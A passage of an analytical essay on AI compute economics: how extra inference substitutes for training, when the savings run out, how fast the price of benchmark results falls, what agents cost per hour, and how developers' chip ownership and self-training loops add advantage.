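Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended these experiments in a 2023 report for Epoch AI, and found that the amount of extra compute per move needed to replace training depended on how well the network played. For weak players, replacing a tenfold increase in training took about 40 times the compute per move. For networks close to perfect play, 13 times the compute per move could replace 40 times the training. At that level, making the network larger no longer improved play by itself, and only more search helped.

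For language models, they gave rough rates for three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Increase in compute per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with several reasoning steps, or that divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

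Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the last row because they had extended a fitted curve to twice the range of their data, and because extra samples eventually stopped helping on an easier mathematics test. When a programming system could submit only ten of its answers, it needed about 28 times as much inference compute to replace a tenfold increase in training compute, and extra inference could not replace a larger increase.

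Each technique can also save training compute only once. The models behind these figures mostly answered without long reasoning, so they had a lot of room to improve with extra inference. Current reasoning models already write a long chain of thought, so a developer may not get the same saving again.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked how a developer with more compute should spend it on mathematics questions. It could build a model about 14 times larger, or keep the smaller one and let it revise its answers or search for better ones. If the training text stays the same, a model M times larger takes M times the compute both to train and to use. A developer that keeps the smaller model can put all of that extra compute into use. For each token that the larger model would write, the smaller one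 can then write:

tokens = M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

Here R is the number of tokens the larger model would generate over its lifetime, divided by the number it was trained on. If R is 0.16, the smaller model can generate about 258 tokens for each token the larger model generates. This falls to 63 if R is 0.79 and to 16 if R is 22, because the compute saved in training is spread over many more answers.

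Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty for the smaller model. When R was low, extra inference generally worked better than the larger model on the three easiest levels, and sometimes on the fourth. On the hardest questions, or when R was high, the larger model usually did better. In Halder and Pehlevan's mathematical model of an AI judge, extra inference similarly does more than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

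The comparison favored the smaller model. The larger one answered each question once, without search or revision, although its developer could have used the same methods. A developer with 14 times the compute would also normally train on more text. Finally, choosing the best method for each question required estimating its difficulty, which takes a lot of compute.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, let both models search. They compared Llemma-7B and Llemma-34B, two mathematics models with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. Their search method scores partial solutions and writes more continuations of the promising ones. A vote weighted by the scores then picks the answer. These are the results on 500 competition problems:

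| Model and method | Solutions per problem | FLOP per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, separate samples | 256 | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 45.5% |
| 7B, search | 32 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% |
| 34B, separate samples | 64 | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 46.7% |
| 34B, search | 32 | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% |

With search, the small model matched the large model's results from separate samples while using an eighth of the compute. But search also improved the large model, which then scored 2.4 points higher than the small one.

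Wu and colleagues report that the 7B model generally needed about half as much compute as the 34B model for similar accuracy. Their figures seem to leave out the compute used by the scoring model, which also had 34 billion parameters. The table's FLOP for separate samples correspond to about 280 tokens per solution for both models, which leaves no compute for a scorer. If the scorer reads every token once and its compute is included, the 7B model needs about 1.5 times as much compute as the 34B model.

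Small models also stopped improving at smaller inference budgets than large models did. In a test of the Pythia models on school mathematics, Wu and colleagues found that the best model size grew about sevenfold when the inference budget grew tenfold. This suggests that users with large inference budgets have more reason to want a large model than users with small budgets.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports the strongest results for small models. With a well-chosen search method, a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on the same 500 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model outscored o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on those problems and on the 2024 AIME, while using less compute. The best method depended heavily on the scoring model and the problem's difficulty. Competition mathematics suits this approach unusually well because the answers are short and developers have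 trained good scoring models for it.

### Comparing models already on the market

Newer evidence covers many more models but doesn't come from controlled experiments. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla grouped published test results by the models' estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. He found that better-trained models score higher at any level of inference compute. He also estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same score.

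His own example gives a lower figure. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million, a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. This is close to the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex, though two such different settings could agree by chance. The figure of 1.4 matches Ord's rule of thumb, but this isn't independent support, because Ord based that rule, in an essay for Forethought, on the work of Jones and of Villalobos and Atkinson.

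The token counts appear to be totals for the whole test. With each of the 198 questions asked once, they average about 560 tokens per question for the better-trained models and 8,100 for the others. The example compares short answers with moderately long reasoning, so it provides little evidence about whether extra inference could let a weaker model match a better-trained one on a problem that already takes millions of tokens.

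These data are observational, so the groups differ in age, design, training data and methods as well as in training compute. Most developers of closed models don't publish their training compute, and outside estimates can be far off. Each group also spans half an order of magnitude, so a model from one group in the example could differ in training compute from a model in the other by about 3 to 30 times.

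The best-matched pair in the data is gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same date. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score by about five times as many points as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, an easier test of AI agents, the smaller model gained more. Each rate of gain is estimated from only two effort settings, so the factor of five is imprecise.

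The SciCode result and the results of Snell and colleagues suggest that inference substitutes for training less effectively on harder tasks. A small model that gains little from extra tokens on hard tasks can't use them to catch up with a larger one. These results conflict with Ruiloba Portilla's statement at one point that inference substitutes for training most effectively on harder, longer tasks.

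### Memory makes long answers expensive

A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually about a third of the size, so it uses about a third as many operations per token. By this estimate, the weaker model in the GPQA example needs only about 4.5 times the inference compute to generate 14 times the tokens. That would be a better tradeoff than the one-for-one exchange between training and inference compute that Gundlach and colleagues assume in their argument for small models.

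Operation counts leave out the time chips spend fetching data from memory. To write each token, a model consults a stored record of all the earlier ones, and the chip has to load that record again every time. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, add this to the usual count. For a short question and a single long answer, their formula becomes:

cost ≈ 2 × P × L + (r + I) × D × L²

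P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, L is the length of the answer in tokens, and D is the size of the record for each token. The constant r depends on the model's design. I is the number of operations a chip could do in the time it takes to load one unit of data.

The first part of the cost is much lower for a small model, but the second part depends only weakly on the model's size and grows with the square of the answer's length. In the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, doubling the number of parameters enlarges the record by only 18%. The smallest of these models takes up 1.2 gigabytes, while its record of 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 gigabytes. The largest model tested has more than 50 times as many parameters, but its record of the same text takes up only 8 gigabytes.

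Sadhukhan and colleagues compare a 14-billion-parameter model writing 8,000 tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model given the same resources. If they count only operations, the smaller model can write about 24,000 tokens, enough to finish most of their problems. If they also count memory use, it can write only about 9,000. The larger model's record of earlier tokens is only about 1.35 times the size of the smaller model's at the same length, and the resources needed rise with the square of length, so the smaller model can write only 1.16 times as many tokens.

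Sadhukhan and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and found that the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models when given the same amount of compute, even when that amount was too small for it to solve 40% of the problems. Reasoning for more than 10,000 tokens was worthwhile only for the two largest models. They therefore advise using additional compute to run a larger model first, up to about 14 billion parameters, and then to reason for longer. The threshold was 7 billion in another family of models, so the 14-billion figure is not a general rule.

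Better software can restore some of the small models' advantage. If a model reads only the most relevant parts of its record for each token, processing time grows much more slowly as the answer gets longer. In one estimate, this let the smallest Qwen3 model do about 26 times as much work in the same time. The analysis also assumes a data centre that serves many requests at once. On a personal computer, loading the model's own parameters can take most of the time, which favours a smaller model.

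### When the saving runs out

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵, and the smaller model needs an extra 10¹⁷ FLOP per answer to do as well. The developer saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training, so the number of answers at which the extra inference has used up the saving is:

break-even = (9 × 10²⁴) / 10¹⁷ = 90 million answers

With fewer answers than that, the smaller model takes less compute overall. With more, the developer should have trained the larger one.

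At an exchange rate of 14 in tokens, a hard question would require about 10¹⁷ extra FLOP. If both models are trained on the standard 20 tokens per parameter, the larger has about 290 billion parameters and the smaller about 91 billion. The break-even point rises as answers get shorter.

| Tokens from the larger model | Tokens from the smaller model | Extra FLOP per answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
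| 1,000 | 14,400 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.4 billion answers |
| 50,000 | 720,000 | 10¹⁷ | 90 million answers |
| 1 million | 14.4 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 4.4 million answers |

In their report for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson imagine a service with 300 million users who each ask one question a day. If every question were hard, the extra inference would use up the compute saved in training after 90 million answers, or about seven hours. With short answers, this would take 4.4 billion answers, or about two weeks. A research institute with 10,000 hard questions would use only 10²¹ extra FLOP, about 0.01% of the compute saved in training. Extra inference therefore suits a user with a few valuable questions, while a company with millions of customers is better off training more.

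These break-even points are probably all too high for long answers, because they count only operations and leave out memory. If memory made the extra inference ten times as expensive, it would cancel the saving in the main example after 9 million answers.

Companies with many customers do the opposite, spending more on training to reduce the cost of each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that 10 to 100 times more training could cut inference compute about tenfold on most tasks. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. The advantage that Roberts and colleagues found for small models trained on far more text remained after further training on examples of the tasks.

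A small developer that can't afford the larger training run might still choose the weaker model. But in the main example, each of the weaker model's answers takes about 4.5 times as much compute as the larger model's. A rival that has already paid for the larger run can charge less and still profit on each answer.

### Inference as a multiplier of training

The two earlier cases treat inference mostly as an alternative to training. A third view is that extra inference widens a training lead. If the better-trained model gains more from each increase in the inference budget, a company that is ahead in training gets further ahead when everyone spends more on inference.

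The third view requires either that the better-trained model's score rise faster with added inference compute or that the weaker model stop improving before it catches up. Showing that better-trained models score higher at every budget is not enough, because they would do so even if a weaker model could always match them by using 14 times as many tokens.

Some evidence points to steeper curves. Krajewski and colleagues found them for repeated sampling on programming problems, and the SciCode results for the two gpt-oss models fit the same pattern. In Levi's linear system, the benefit of a steeper slope grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so a developer who plans to make many attempts has more reason to train.

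The evidence that weaker models stop improving too early is broader. Small models levelled off first in the tests by Wu and colleagues, and Snell and colleagues found that extra inference produced only small gains on their hardest questions. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models had greater reach and reliability, which also fits this view. If the newer models' only advantage had been needing fewer tokens, a user could have matched them by giving an older model a larger token budget.

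Reinforcement learning is the most direct example of how training can make inference more valuable. Ord estimated that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. According to Epoch AI, he based this on two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI considers the estimate weak because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts contain few points, and training methods have probably improved since.

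Ord and Epoch AI agree, however, that more inference is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already solve. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference, so inference cannot replace training for those tasks. Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs, so a developer that pays for the training then has a reason to spend more on inference too.

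The third view fits less well where a weaker model can already solve the problem. On tau2-bench the smaller gpt-oss model gained more from extra tokens, and on easier mathematics small models with search caught up with much larger ones. Once the better model has little room to improve, extra inference narrows the gap. A training lead therefore matters most on problems near the limit of what the best models can do, and least on routine work.

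### Rules based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, argues that developers can stay below such a threshold and match the best models' abilities through inference. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported results after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. But o1 also reasons at length, so the comparison can't separate the effect of inference from the effect of better training methods. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds are still useful because the best results need more training. The exchange rates between training and inference compute support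 a narrower worry that someone with a few dangerous questions could make a model below the threshold perform like one trained with ten times the compute, provided the weaker model can solve the task at all. The Commission's guidelines count the compute that developers use to generate synthetic training data, but not the compute that users put into running a finished model, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they offer and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. Developers can't set such a limit for a model with published weights, so he would instead require disclosure in the documentation released with the model.

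## Whether falling prices outrun rising budgets

If prices fall fast enough, a large budget only gets users the same results sooner. But the largest budgets are growing too, so by the time everyone can afford today's best results, the richest users may have better ones.

### How fast the price of a result falls

In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

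The price of reaching a benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price falls 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competition and better technology bring the price down. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

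Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price anyone charged for that model, then compared models with similar scores. Among the models that offered the best value when they appeared, prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on practice problems for the AIME mathematics contest. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and is compatible with anything from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall.

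Some of this fall may come from developers accepting lower profits, which can't continue forever. To separate that effect from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company with chips can sell access to these models, so competition should keep prices close to cost. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.4-fold of that, which leaves roughly 3-fold a year for better algorithms. The result is almost the same with a newer estimate from Epoch AI, which found that a dollar of AI chips buys 49% more performance each year.

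Ruiloba Portilla got a much higher figure from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. He chose a series of minimum scores and tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each one. The median fall was 73-fold a year, but this figure depends heavily on the method. An average weighted by the precision of each trend gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold if a single minimum score is left out. The trend for that score included o1, which was so expensive to run that the drop in price to later models looks enormous.

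### Why the estimates are so far apart

How fast prices fall depends heavily on the score. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest group of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest group fell 1.7-fold. Earlier estimates by Epoch AI, which tracked the price per token, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score.

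The price of a result can also fall while the price per token rises. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI gives the example of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, which took about 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much, but the whole test cost about a third as much.

This helps to explain why *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest fall in prices. Zhu calculated a price index for the whole market instead of following the cheapest models, and found that list prices per token, adjusted for capability, fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A per-token index misses any saving from using fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price of completed tasks, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it had risen or fallen. They covered only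 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier of cheapest options, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

In Zhu's index, individual models hardly got cheaper after release, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more for a similar price. A company that keeps using an old model because its software is built around that model saves almost nothing. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

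All these estimates assume that a test score reflects the same ability in old and new models, which may not be true if developers trained the new models on the test's questions. Six of the tests behind Zhu's measure of capability showed signs of this. Depending on the statistical method, the estimated price fall was 40–59% a year with those tests and 29–32% without them, although the ranking of models hardly changed. Epoch AI adds that small models distilled from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. The price of a given quality of real work therefore probably falls more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score, though nobody has measured by how much.

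### When $10 buys what $10,000 buys today

Suppose that one user can spend $10,000 on a question and another only $10. If the price of any given result falls by the same factor every year, the second user gets the first user's result after:

delay in years = ln(larger budget / smaller budget) / ln(yearly price fall)

The thousandfold difference disappears in 2.7 years at Roodman's average rate and in 4.3 years at the lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

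| Yearly price fall | Until the result costs $1,000 | Until it costs $100 | Until it costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 73-fold | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

A constant rate is a simplification. If the price decline slows steadily over two years, from the initial rate that Roodman and Bye report to the later one, and then continues at that later rate, the user with $10 still waits about 2.7 years, but a user with $100 waits only about 16 months. The last tenfold price reduction takes almost as long as the first two together.

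The calculation also assumes that developers sell the newer models to everyone and that prices fall as quickly for this kind of work as they do for tests. Epoch AI suggests that the fall might slow down because models below a certain size may be unable to handle a wide range of long tasks, however well developers train them.

Finally, inference has to account for the whole $10,000. In a July 2026 note on measuring agents, METR recommends counting every cost, including running experiments. If an expert charges $500 to check the answer, the total falls from $10,500 to $510, and the user with $10 still can't afford it.

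The larger budget is unlikely to stay at $10,000. Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the leader's budget for one question grew at the same rate while the other user's stayed at $10, the delay would lengthen.

| Year of the leader's result | Leader's budget | Delay if prices fall 13-fold a year | Delay if prices fall 5-fold a year |
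|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 1 | $40,000 | 3.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 2 | $160,000 | 3.8 years | 6.0 years |
| 3 | $640,000 | 4.3 years | 6.9 years |

In this example everyone eventually gets each result, but the poorer user falls further behind the leader every year. Budgets for single questions probably grow less than fourfold, since companies also spend on training and on serving more customers.

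The delay is much shorter where extra spending soon stops helping. If spending more than $100 on a task doesn't improve the result, the rest of the leader's $10,000 is wasted, and at Roodman's average rate the user with $10 catches up in less than a year. Raising the leader's budget further would not lengthen the delay.

### Cheaper results and more expensive records

Achieving the best score has become more expensive, even though matching older scores has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the test, though each figure is based on only five to seven record-setting models. For example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

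The share of progress that came from higher spending varies by test. On GPQA Diamond, among models that offered the best value, scores at a constant cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. Record scores rose 48% faster than scores at a constant cost on GPQA Diamond, 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on the AIME problems. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved results on the last two tests without directly making each run more expensive. These figures are statistical associations, and developers may have released better and more expensive models at the same time for other reasons.

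On the AIME problems, a larger budget bought only a short lead. Models that cost 10 cents to run scored about the same as models that had cost $1 three months earlier. This price drop was unusually fast. At the average rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated for this test, a tenfold drop would take about 11 months.

METR distinguishes two ways to describe such progress. Testers can fix the amount spent and compare scores, or fix the score and compare the amounts spent. The estimates of falling prices use the second method. Both methods can describe the same new model, as in the invented example below.

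| Spending per task | Older model's score | Newer model's score |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 50% |
| $10 | 50% | 62% |
| $100 | 55% | 74% |
| $1,000 | 55% | 80% |

The price of a 50% score falls tenfold, from $10 to $1. But a user who spends $1 gains ten points from the new model, while a user who spends $1,000 gains 25, so the gap between their scores doubles from 15 points to 30. There is no price fall to calculate for a score of 60%, because the older model can't reach it at any price.

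According to METR, the price of reaching a fixed score would be enough to compare models if each new model cut the price of every score by the same factor. METR doubts this because new models seem to improve most at high spending, and it cites the gains in reach and reliability that McFadyen and colleagues measured. A score at one fixed budget is also misleading if the model would keep improving with more money.

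With prices falling 13-fold a year, poorer users soon get what richer users have now. The gap between them may not be closing, because that depends on what richer users can buy by then.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Agents' tasks have been getting longer, so the price of reaching a given score on a fixed test is a poor guide to what agents cost. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether the best models' costs are rising even faster than their time horizons.

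Ord used a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending to calculate the models' hourly costs. He divided the cost of a task at a model's horizon by the time a person would need to do it, so an agent that spends $20 on a task that would take a person two hours has an hourly cost of $10. Each model's hourly cost is lowest at a particular level of spending. Beyond that level, longer tasks cost more per hour, until extra spending hardly extends the horizon.

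The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. Costs were much higher near the models' limits, rising to $13 for Grok 4. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer.

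Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord calls moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend partly reflects rising spending, and the longest tasks a model can do will at first be too expensive for most users.

Ord points out that the chart covers few models and that METR appears to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1, so o3 and GPT-5 might cost several times less than estimated. These two models provide much of the evidence for rising hourly costs.

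The calculation also makes an hour of work look more expensive than it is. The chart shows the horizon a model reaches when METR limits spending per task, and the calculation divides that limit by the horizon. But successes on tasks well beyond the horizon help to raise it, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those longer tasks. GPT-5 needs a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of between one and two hours, but its median successful run on tasks of that length cost about $1.29.

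METR's records of individual runs allow a more direct estimate: multiply the tokens in each run by the model's market price, then compare the result with the cost of paying a person. On tasks near the time horizon of recent leading models, successful runs cost about 3% as much as a person. That share has not risen as the models improved, and it was no larger for longer successful tasks than for shorter ones.

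A strict spending limit also made little difference to the pace of progress. Under this limit, a run counts as a success only if it costs no more than 1/32 of what a person would, which is $3.75 per hour of work at Ord's wage for an engineer. With the limit, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, almost as fast as without it.

The 3% figure probably understates the cost of ordinary work, because models tend to succeed on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failed runs raises the cost of some reasoning models, especially o1 and o3, but costs still show no upward trend across models. The prices are also approximate, since the records don't separate the tokens a model reads from those it writes. The lack of an upward trend is therefore better supported than the exact percentage.

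### Which claims conflict

Redwood Research expects this pattern when most of the extra computation goes into larger tasks. In its account, an agent's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's does, until the agent nears the limit of its ability, and then rises faster. With a better model, the cost stays proportional for longer tasks. If the horizon grows from one hour to eight and the cost of a task rises from $4 to $32, the agent still costs about 3% as much as an engineer. If the cost rises to $400 instead, the agent costs 42% as much, and the progress has come partly from spending more on the same amount of work.

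Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception. Its charts illustrate the distinction with invented data and so don't test it, but METR's records support it for software tasks.

On those tasks, Ord's claim that hourly costs are rising conflicts with the data from individual runs. Those data are more reliable for judging what a company would usually pay, because they are based on what each agent spent and include newer models.

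Epoch AI replied to Ord that the burden of paying for inference may not last, because it expects the price of a given ability to fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, its hypothetical $50,000 job would cost $500 after two years. This reply mostly addresses a different question from Ord's, so both could be right. Ord's chart includes only models that were among the best when they came out, so it can't show how cheaply a later model does the same work.

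The rising cost of records on GPQA Diamond is also compatible with agents' steady costs. Each question takes a person the same time whichever model answers it, so a more expensive record means the model costs more relative to a person. On software tasks, much of the extra spending pays for longer jobs. Richer users are therefore more likely to gain an advantage by spending more on difficult questions of a fixed size than on ordinary software work, where even a small company can afford 3% of an engineer's wage.

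Ord's figures are more useful for showing what a higher spending limit buys. GPT-5's hourly costs imply a limit of about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one. A user with 24 times as much to spend could therefore give the model tasks about 2.7 times as long. An error in the token price would change both limits by the same factor, so it wouldn't affect this comparison. If the horizon under a tight limit keeps doubling every three months, the user with the smaller budget would get the same increase from newer models in about four months.

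## What owning the chips and the models adds

A rich customer who spends more on inference just gets better answers. A developer that spends more can also train its next model on the answers. It pays for the chips rather than the list price, and it can run models that it doesn't sell. These advantages might keep it ahead even if prices fall enough for its customers to afford every result it now charges for.

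### Who holds the chips

Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, 2026, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, but OpenAI still spends more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, while Anthropic's bills for the first nine months of 2026 total about $19 billion.

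MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, and smaller Chinese developers like them can't easily pay for more compute with revenue from sales. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Few of the leading developers own most of the chips they use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta train leading models on their own chips. Some other developers mainly rent chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

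Renting compute can be expensive even for a large developer. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72.

A small company that rents chips by the month has the same problem but can't solve it the way Anthropic can. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Much of that is for dedicated data centres that should replace the short-term chips at a lower cost. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to cover losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults, a guarantee few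 start-ups could get from a supplier. But the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic will still owe the money if customers stop finding extra inference useful.

### Why busy chips are cheaper

To generate one token, a chip has to load the model's parameters from memory. This takes much longer than the arithmetic for that token, so a chip that serves one user spends most of its time waiting for data. If 20 users each need a token from the same model, the chip can load the parameters once and use them for all 20, which is called batching.

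Suppose a model's 100 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes. A pair of chips can hold 280 gigabytes, read 10,000 gigabytes a second and perform 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it costs $6 an hour to rent. Loading the model takes a hundredth of a second, so one user gets 100 tokens a second. Adding users costs almost nothing until the arithmetic takes as long as the loading:

largest free batch = (operations per second × loading time) / (2 × parameters) = 200 users

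The saving is smaller in long conversations because the chips must also load a separate record of each user's earlier tokens. The table compares very short records with records of 8 gigabytes, the size Sadhukhan and colleagues give for 32,000 tokens in the largest model they tested.

| Users at once | Record per user | Tokens per second, all users | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
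| 1 | Very small | 100 | $16.70 |
| 20 | Very small | 2,000 | $0.83 |
| 200 | Very small | 20,000 | $0.08 |
| 1 | 8 gigabytes | 93 | $18.00 |
| 20 | 8 gigabytes | 770 | $2.20 |

Batching, or serving several users at once, cuts the cost per token twentyfold for 20 users with short records, but only about eightfold if their records are long. Long records also nearly fill the memory, so the chips can't serve many more users at once. Batching therefore saves least on long reasoning, which uses the most tokens.

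Renting by the token gives small users most of this saving, since the provider batches their requests with those of other customers. Someone who runs a downloaded model alone loses the saving unless they use repeated sampling, where 200 attempts at one question fill a batch. A small developer with few customers has more difficulty keeping its chips busy. They may be half idle at night, when a large developer can switch spare chips to training.

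Customers also pay a markup. Reported figures used by Epoch AI imply that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference to earn $4.5 billion in 2025, or $1.67 of revenue per dollar of inference. The markup seems to have grown since. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Nolan's figures imply revenue of about $16 billion, which is at least $5.50 for each dollar spent on serving customers.

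If Anthropic spends as much per token on its own use as on serving customers, each dollar it spends buys about 5.5 times as much inference as a customer's dollar. On a test where scores rise ten points with each tenfold increase in budget, that advantage adds about seven points. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman estimated, a customer's dollar would buy as much inference in about eight months as Anthropic's does today.

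Anthropic's cheap inference is probably less of an advantage while chips are scarce. Chip time spent on an internal project can't be used to serve paying customers, so Anthropic gives up that revenue. Internal use is only worthwhile when the chips would otherwise be idle or the project is worth more than the lost sales.

### Turning answers into a better model

A customer who pays for a thousand attempts at a problem ends up with one good answer. The developer can use the same answer to improve its model. Ord describes a loop with these steps:

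1. Run the current model with a lot of inference per problem, so that it gives better answers than it normally would.
2. Check the answers and keep the good ones.
3. Train a new model to give answers of that quality with little inference.
4. Repeat with the new model.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 10% of attempts. With 22 attempts and a reliable way to check answers, it solves 90% of the problems. A developer that does this for a million problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, generates 220 billion tokens, worth $8.8 million at Fable 5.2's output price. If training on the right answers raises the success rate to 50%, four attempts solve 94% of such problems, so every later user needs less than a fifth as many attempts. The developer pays the $8.8 million once and starts its next round with a better model.

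Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a system that Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It began with an untrained neural network. In each round, two copies of the network played 25,000 games, choosing their moves by a search that ran the network thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win.

After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, with a rating of 5,185. The best human players have ratings in the low 3,000s.

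Without any search, the final network's rating was 3,055. By the usual formula for such ratings, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Training had turned a random network into one that played like a professional without search, but the best play still needed a large inference budget. A developer that runs this loop gets a better model at every inference budget, but still has a reason to spend heavily on inference.

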